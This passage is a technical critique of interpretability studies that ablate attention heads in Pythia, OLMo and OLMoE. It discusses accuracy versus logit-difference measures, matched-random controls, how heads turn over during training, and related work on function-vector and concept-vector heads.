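Xu counts a prompt as correct only if "Mary" is the most probable of all tokens. OLMoE ranks "Mary" above "John" on 99.6% of the prompts, but on about 41% it ranks some other token, such as a function word or punctuation mark, above both names. Accuracy can therefore rise or fall without any change in how the model chooses between the names.

This affects the most surprising result in the table, Pythia's 7-point improvement. Before the ablation, Pythia already ranked the right name above the wrong one on 99.8% of prompts, so ranking the names correctly more often can account for at most 0.2 points. The rest must come from prompts where some other token had ranked first.

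Ablation can also do damage that accuracy doesn't show. Removing OLMoE's S-inhibition candidates left its accuracy unchanged but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. On a prompt with those values, the right name would go from 52 times as probable as the wrong one to 2.6 times. Xu describes OLMoE's name movers as determining which name gets the higher logit, and its S-inhibition heads as determining the size of the gap. He recommends reporting both accuracy and the logit difference, which is good advice for any test of this kind.

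Removing both the name-mover and the S-inhibition candidates from Pythia lowered accuracy by 53 points. Their separate effects add up to a loss of only 26 points, since removing the name-mover candidates alone raised accuracy by 7 points and removing the S-inhibition candidates alone lowered it by 33. Removing both also reduced the logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47, so the model slightly preferred "John". The name-mover candidates therefore seem to support the right answer, but other heads can compensate when they are removed. Xu draws a similar conclusion about a redundant late route, but he also reports that removing "the entire late-layer set" raised accuracy by 8 points. That is hard to reconcile with the 53-point loss if the set includes the S-inhibition candidates.

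### Five outcomes of a screen

The other three tasks were:

- **Greater-than:** complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.
- **Successor:** continue a sequence such as five days of the week.
- **Variable binding:** complete "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in" with "Paris".

Xu sorts the results into five outcomes. The last two columns give changes in accuracy in percentage points:

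| Outcome | Rule | Example | Selected heads | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary cause | Largest effect of any screen, and at least three times the control | Greater-than heads in Pythia | −69 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Secondary cause | Usually at least 10 points and three times the control, but another screen has a larger effect | S-inhibition candidates in Pythia, on IOI | −33 | −4.4 ± 7.3 |
| Correlate | Heads attend as expected, but removing them does little or no harm | Name-mover candidates in Pythia, on IOI | +7 | +2.7 ± 4.0 |
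| Interferer | Removing the heads helps, both as a group and singly | Variable-binding heads in Pythia | +37 | −7.6 |
| Null | Within about one standard deviation of the control | Successor heads in OLMoE | −2 | −21.3 ± 31.7 |

The interferers are five heads in Pythia that Xu selected because they attended most to the right city, but they gave the wrong city nearly as much attention. Removing all five raised accuracy from 49% to 86%, and removing any one raised it by 13 to 23 points. The logit difference also rose by 1.04, so the model did get better at choosing between the cities.

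A head that interferes with one task can support another. L8H7 and L12H1 are among both these five heads and the five S-inhibition candidates whose removal lowered Pythia's performance on IOI by 33 points. L8H5 is in the set whose removal lowered Pythia's performance on greater-than by 69 points. "Interferer" therefore describes what a head does on a particular task and wouldn't make sense as a name for a type of head.

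Four of the five interferers attend mainly to the first token, as attention sinks do. When Xu excluded such heads and took the next-best candidates, removing the new set lowered accuracy by 16 points, so those heads support the task. The same filter failed in OLMo, where all five original candidates attended mainly to the first token. Removing them lowered accuracy by 27 points, while removing the filtered set lowered it by less than one. A group ablation can hide differences between heads. Ablating OLMo's original five one at a time showed that three helped the task, L2H7 made almost no difference, and removing L12H9 raised accuracy by 13 points.

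Xu goes too far when he suggests that the effect of ablating a group of heads is roughly the sum of the effects of ablating each head alone. For Pythia's interferers, the individual effects add up to at least 65 percentage points, but accuracy started at 49% and couldn't have risen by more than 51 points.

### How much weight the results can bear

The study's only author also developed the method it relies on, and the study tests just one trained copy of each model. Most of its task-specific sets are cut off at exactly five heads, which may leave out part of a circuit or include heads that don't belong to it.

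Xu doesn't always follow his own rules. He lists OLMo's name-mover candidates as a secondary cause, but the effect of removing them is within one standard deviation of the control, which should count as a null result. He also names OLMo's successor heads as that task's primary cause. Removing them lowered performance by 81 points, only 1.4 times as much as removing random heads from the same layer (57.5 ± 18.1). All five successor heads are in layer 0, where many heads process the input for the rest of the network and removing almost any five is destructive. Only 11 other heads in that layer were available as controls, so the ten random sets must have overlapped heavily. Xu acknowledges that controls in layer 0 are weak and puts more trust in results from later layers.

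Xu's IOI results show only that a screen which finds important heads in one model may find unimportant ones in another. He claims more than this, that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model have the same primary screen with a similar effect. But previous-token heads are the primary cause in five of the 12, and on variable binding, removing them lowered OLMo's score by 32 points and OLMoE's by 38, which is fairly similar. Xu also proposes that mixture-of-experts models rely on previous-token heads for many tasks, because these heads were OLMoE's primary cause on every task except IOI. That pattern could easily be peculiar to OLMoE, the only mixture-of-experts model he tested.

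His reason for leaving out GPT-2 small is probably mistaken. He writes that a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters can't do IOI, since it got 13% of prompts right and preferred the right name on only 57%. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small prefers the right name on more than 99% of very similar prompts. The preprint doesn't name the checkpoint, but *Spectral Probe-Circuits* uses the name "GPT-2 124M" for Xu's separately trained replica, so he almost certainly tested that replica and not the model OpenAI released.

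The mix-up matters because GPT-2 small is the one model where his two scores could have been checked against labels from path patching. The scores would probably have matched those labels, since the labelled name movers attend mainly to "Mary" and the S-inhibition heads to the second "John". Without that check, a poor result in Pythia could mean either that Pythia does the task differently or that the score identifies the wrong heads.

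### Heads that represent a concept and heads that drive the answer

Independent evidence also suggests that a head can carry the right information without contributing much to the answer. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared two ways of choosing heads in two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen 2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt gave the model examples of one of seven relations, such as antonyms, to continue. Each relation appeared in open questions in English and in another language, and in multiple-choice questions in English.

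Researchers used activation patching to find function-vector heads. They scrambled the examples in a prompt so that the prompt no longer showed the relation, replaced one head's output with its average output from intact prompts, and measured how much more probable the right answer became.

They found what they call concept-vector heads by comparing only the heads' outputs. For each head, they calculated the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts. They then correlated these similarities with a table that had a 1 for pairs that shared a relation and a 0 for other pairs. A head scores high if its outputs are similar whenever the relation is the same, whatever the language or question format.

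The two methods chose different heads:

| Model | Shared heads in the top 5 | In the top 20 | In the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, the two lists of 100 heads share 28, more than the roughly ten expected if both were drawn at random from the model's 1,024 heads. But in all four models, it would have been wrong to label the five heads with the most consistent representation of "antonym" as the heads that produce antonyms.

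The concept-vector heads contain usable information. Opiełka and colleagues added up the outputs of each set of heads on antonym prompts and inserted the sum into Llama 3.1 70B as it processed "salty" in a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations. When the sums came from English open questions, they raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points for the function-vector heads and 49 for the concept-vector heads. When the sums came from multiple-choice questions, the concept-vector heads still raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 points, but the function-vector heads mostly raised the probability of an opening bracket, which is part of the multiple-choice format.

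So a head's output can change the answer when a researcher amplifies it, even if the head does little in normal use. The patching test restores only one head at a time, so if the model needs several concept-vector heads together, each could seem to have no effect.

### Using other tasks as a control

A matched-random control shows that the selected heads matter more than others, but not that they matter specifically for the task, because some components may be important for everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks, including IOI, addition and school science questions, in five models of two to four billion parameters.

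They used a fast approximation of activation patching to find the most important 10% of attention heads and MLP blocks for each of 1,000 examples. A task's circuit was the set of components that were in this top 10% for at least half of the examples. They then removed each circuit and tested the model on every task, using 200 new examples.

The circuits were consistent. In the median case, the task's circuit covered 89% of the components that mattered for an individual example. For most tasks, removing the circuit also hurt performance more than removing a random set with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks. But the circuits weren't specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With a different approximation, the gap was 5.4 points.

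MLP blocks account for much of this overlap, so it is weaker evidence about attention heads than it seems. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. The other three were attention heads. One was an attention sink, and two attended to the relevant words whatever the task.

When Li and Subramani divided the MLP blocks into individual neurons, the gap grew to 27 or 29 points, but the circuits became much less consistent across examples. The neurons shared by at least half of a task's examples covered only about 4% of those that mattered for any one example. The two approximations also selected different components, so their circuits for the same task had less in common than one approximation's circuits for two different tasks.

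Removing candidate heads on unrelated tasks as well gives a better test of their label. In Xu's results, removing the previous-token heads from Pythia lowered the score by 82 points on IOI, 28 on the successor task, 6 on variable binding and 0 on greater-than. The small effects on the last two tasks show that the large effect on IOI doesn't come from general damage to the model. But the heads also matter for the successor task, so "previous-token head" is a better label than one that names IOI.

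### How ablation can mislead

Ablation can miss a head's role when other heads compensate for its loss, as the backup name movers do. Researchers usually deal with this by removing several heads together. A model with 144 heads has 10,296 pairs and many more sets of three or more, so they need a structural measure or a good guess to choose which to try.

Ablation can also change a model's output for reasons unrelated to the information the head carried. Later layers were trained on the activations that occur in normal use, and ablating a head gives them different ones. Suppose a head writes +1 when the first name in a sentence is the repeated one and −1 when it is the second. Replacing its output with the average gives 0, a value the head never writes. The 0 might have no effect on later components, or it might change their output in ways unrelated to the missing information. Removing a large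 output also changes how layer normalisation rescales everything else in the residual stream.

A matched-random control removes some of this error, since it disturbs the model in the same way. But heads in the same layer can write outputs of very different sizes, and a random set with small outputs disturbs the model less. Choosing control heads with outputs of similar size would make the comparison fairer. Another option is to replace each head's output with its output on a different prompt, as activation patching does. Each output is then one that the head normally produces, although the combination may still be unusual.

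The choice of replacement affects how to interpret Xu's interferers. He thinks these heads harm variable binding by adding a first-token signal that competes with the answer, and that ablation removes this signal. But if the signal is much the same on every prompt, replacing the output with its average leaves the signal in place. Mean ablation removes what varies between prompts, which in these heads probably includes information about the two cities. Setting the outputs to zero, as he did in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, would remove both the signal and this information. Comparing the two ablations on these five heads would test his explanation. The choice doesn't always matter, since Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions with mean ablation as with zero ablation.

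### Other training runs and other checkpoints

Two models with the same design and training data can still use different heads. The six copies of Xu's codeword model differed only in their random starting point, but the spectral measure selected four heads in layer 0 in one copy and heads in layers 5 to 7 in the other five. When Xu removed the selected heads from one of those five copies, its accuracy fell from 53% to 27%. When he instead removed the four layer-0 heads selected in the first copy, accuracy fell to 25%, so the measure had missed heads that were just as important.

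Heads can also change roles within a single training run. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, followed the heads that make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". They tested each head at the verb's position in two ways: replacing its output with an average, and replacing it with the head's output from the same sentence with the subject switched between singular and plural.

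Pythia 1B had learned subject-verb agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000, when it got 99% of sentence pairs right. At that step, L15H7 and L15H2 carried nearly all the information about the subject's number to the verb. By step 18,000, L13H7 had become the most important head, and it remained so until the end of training. In the final model, averaging L13H7's output removed 67% of the preference for the right verb. Accuracy hardly changed as the heads' roles shifted (it was 95% at the end), so nobody could have noticed the shift from the model's behaviour.

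Yao and colleagues repeated the test on ten training runs of Pythia 410M. The top three heads changed between step 2,000 and the end of training in every model, including Pythia 1B.

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, found similar turnover among induction heads, which he identified by where they attend. He compared the first set of heads to pass his threshold with the final set. The fraction of heads in either set that were in both was 0.33 in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B and 0.29 in OLMoE. In OLMo 1B, heads joined the set but none left. In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads, L7H15 and L6H1, lost the induction pattern almost completely, as their selectivity fell from about 160 times what evenly spread attention would give to 3 times or less.

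Xu ablated former induction heads that had lost their induction attention pattern, and reports that some still mattered for induction. These had become duplicate-token heads, which still contributed because finding the earlier copy of a token is one step of induction. The heads that had become attention sinks no longer mattered. A screen for the induction pattern would miss the duplicate-token heads.

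The set of induction heads can stay the same as training continues, at least over a short period. When the GPT-2 replica was trained for about half a billion more tokens on a different collection of English web text, the same five induction heads passed the threshold before and after.

A circuit's algorithm may be more stable than the heads that carry it out. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed the IOI circuit through training and across model sizes, and found that the algorithm often stayed the same while individual components changed. It also found that name movers and successor heads appear after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. These findings don't necessarily conflict with Xu's IOI results. The 2024 study used models from the Pythia family, while Xu compared three models with different designs or training data, and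 his ablations tested which heads matter, not what algorithm they carry out. A type such as "name mover" may therefore be worth looking for in another model or checkpoint, but the heads of that type have to be located again each time.
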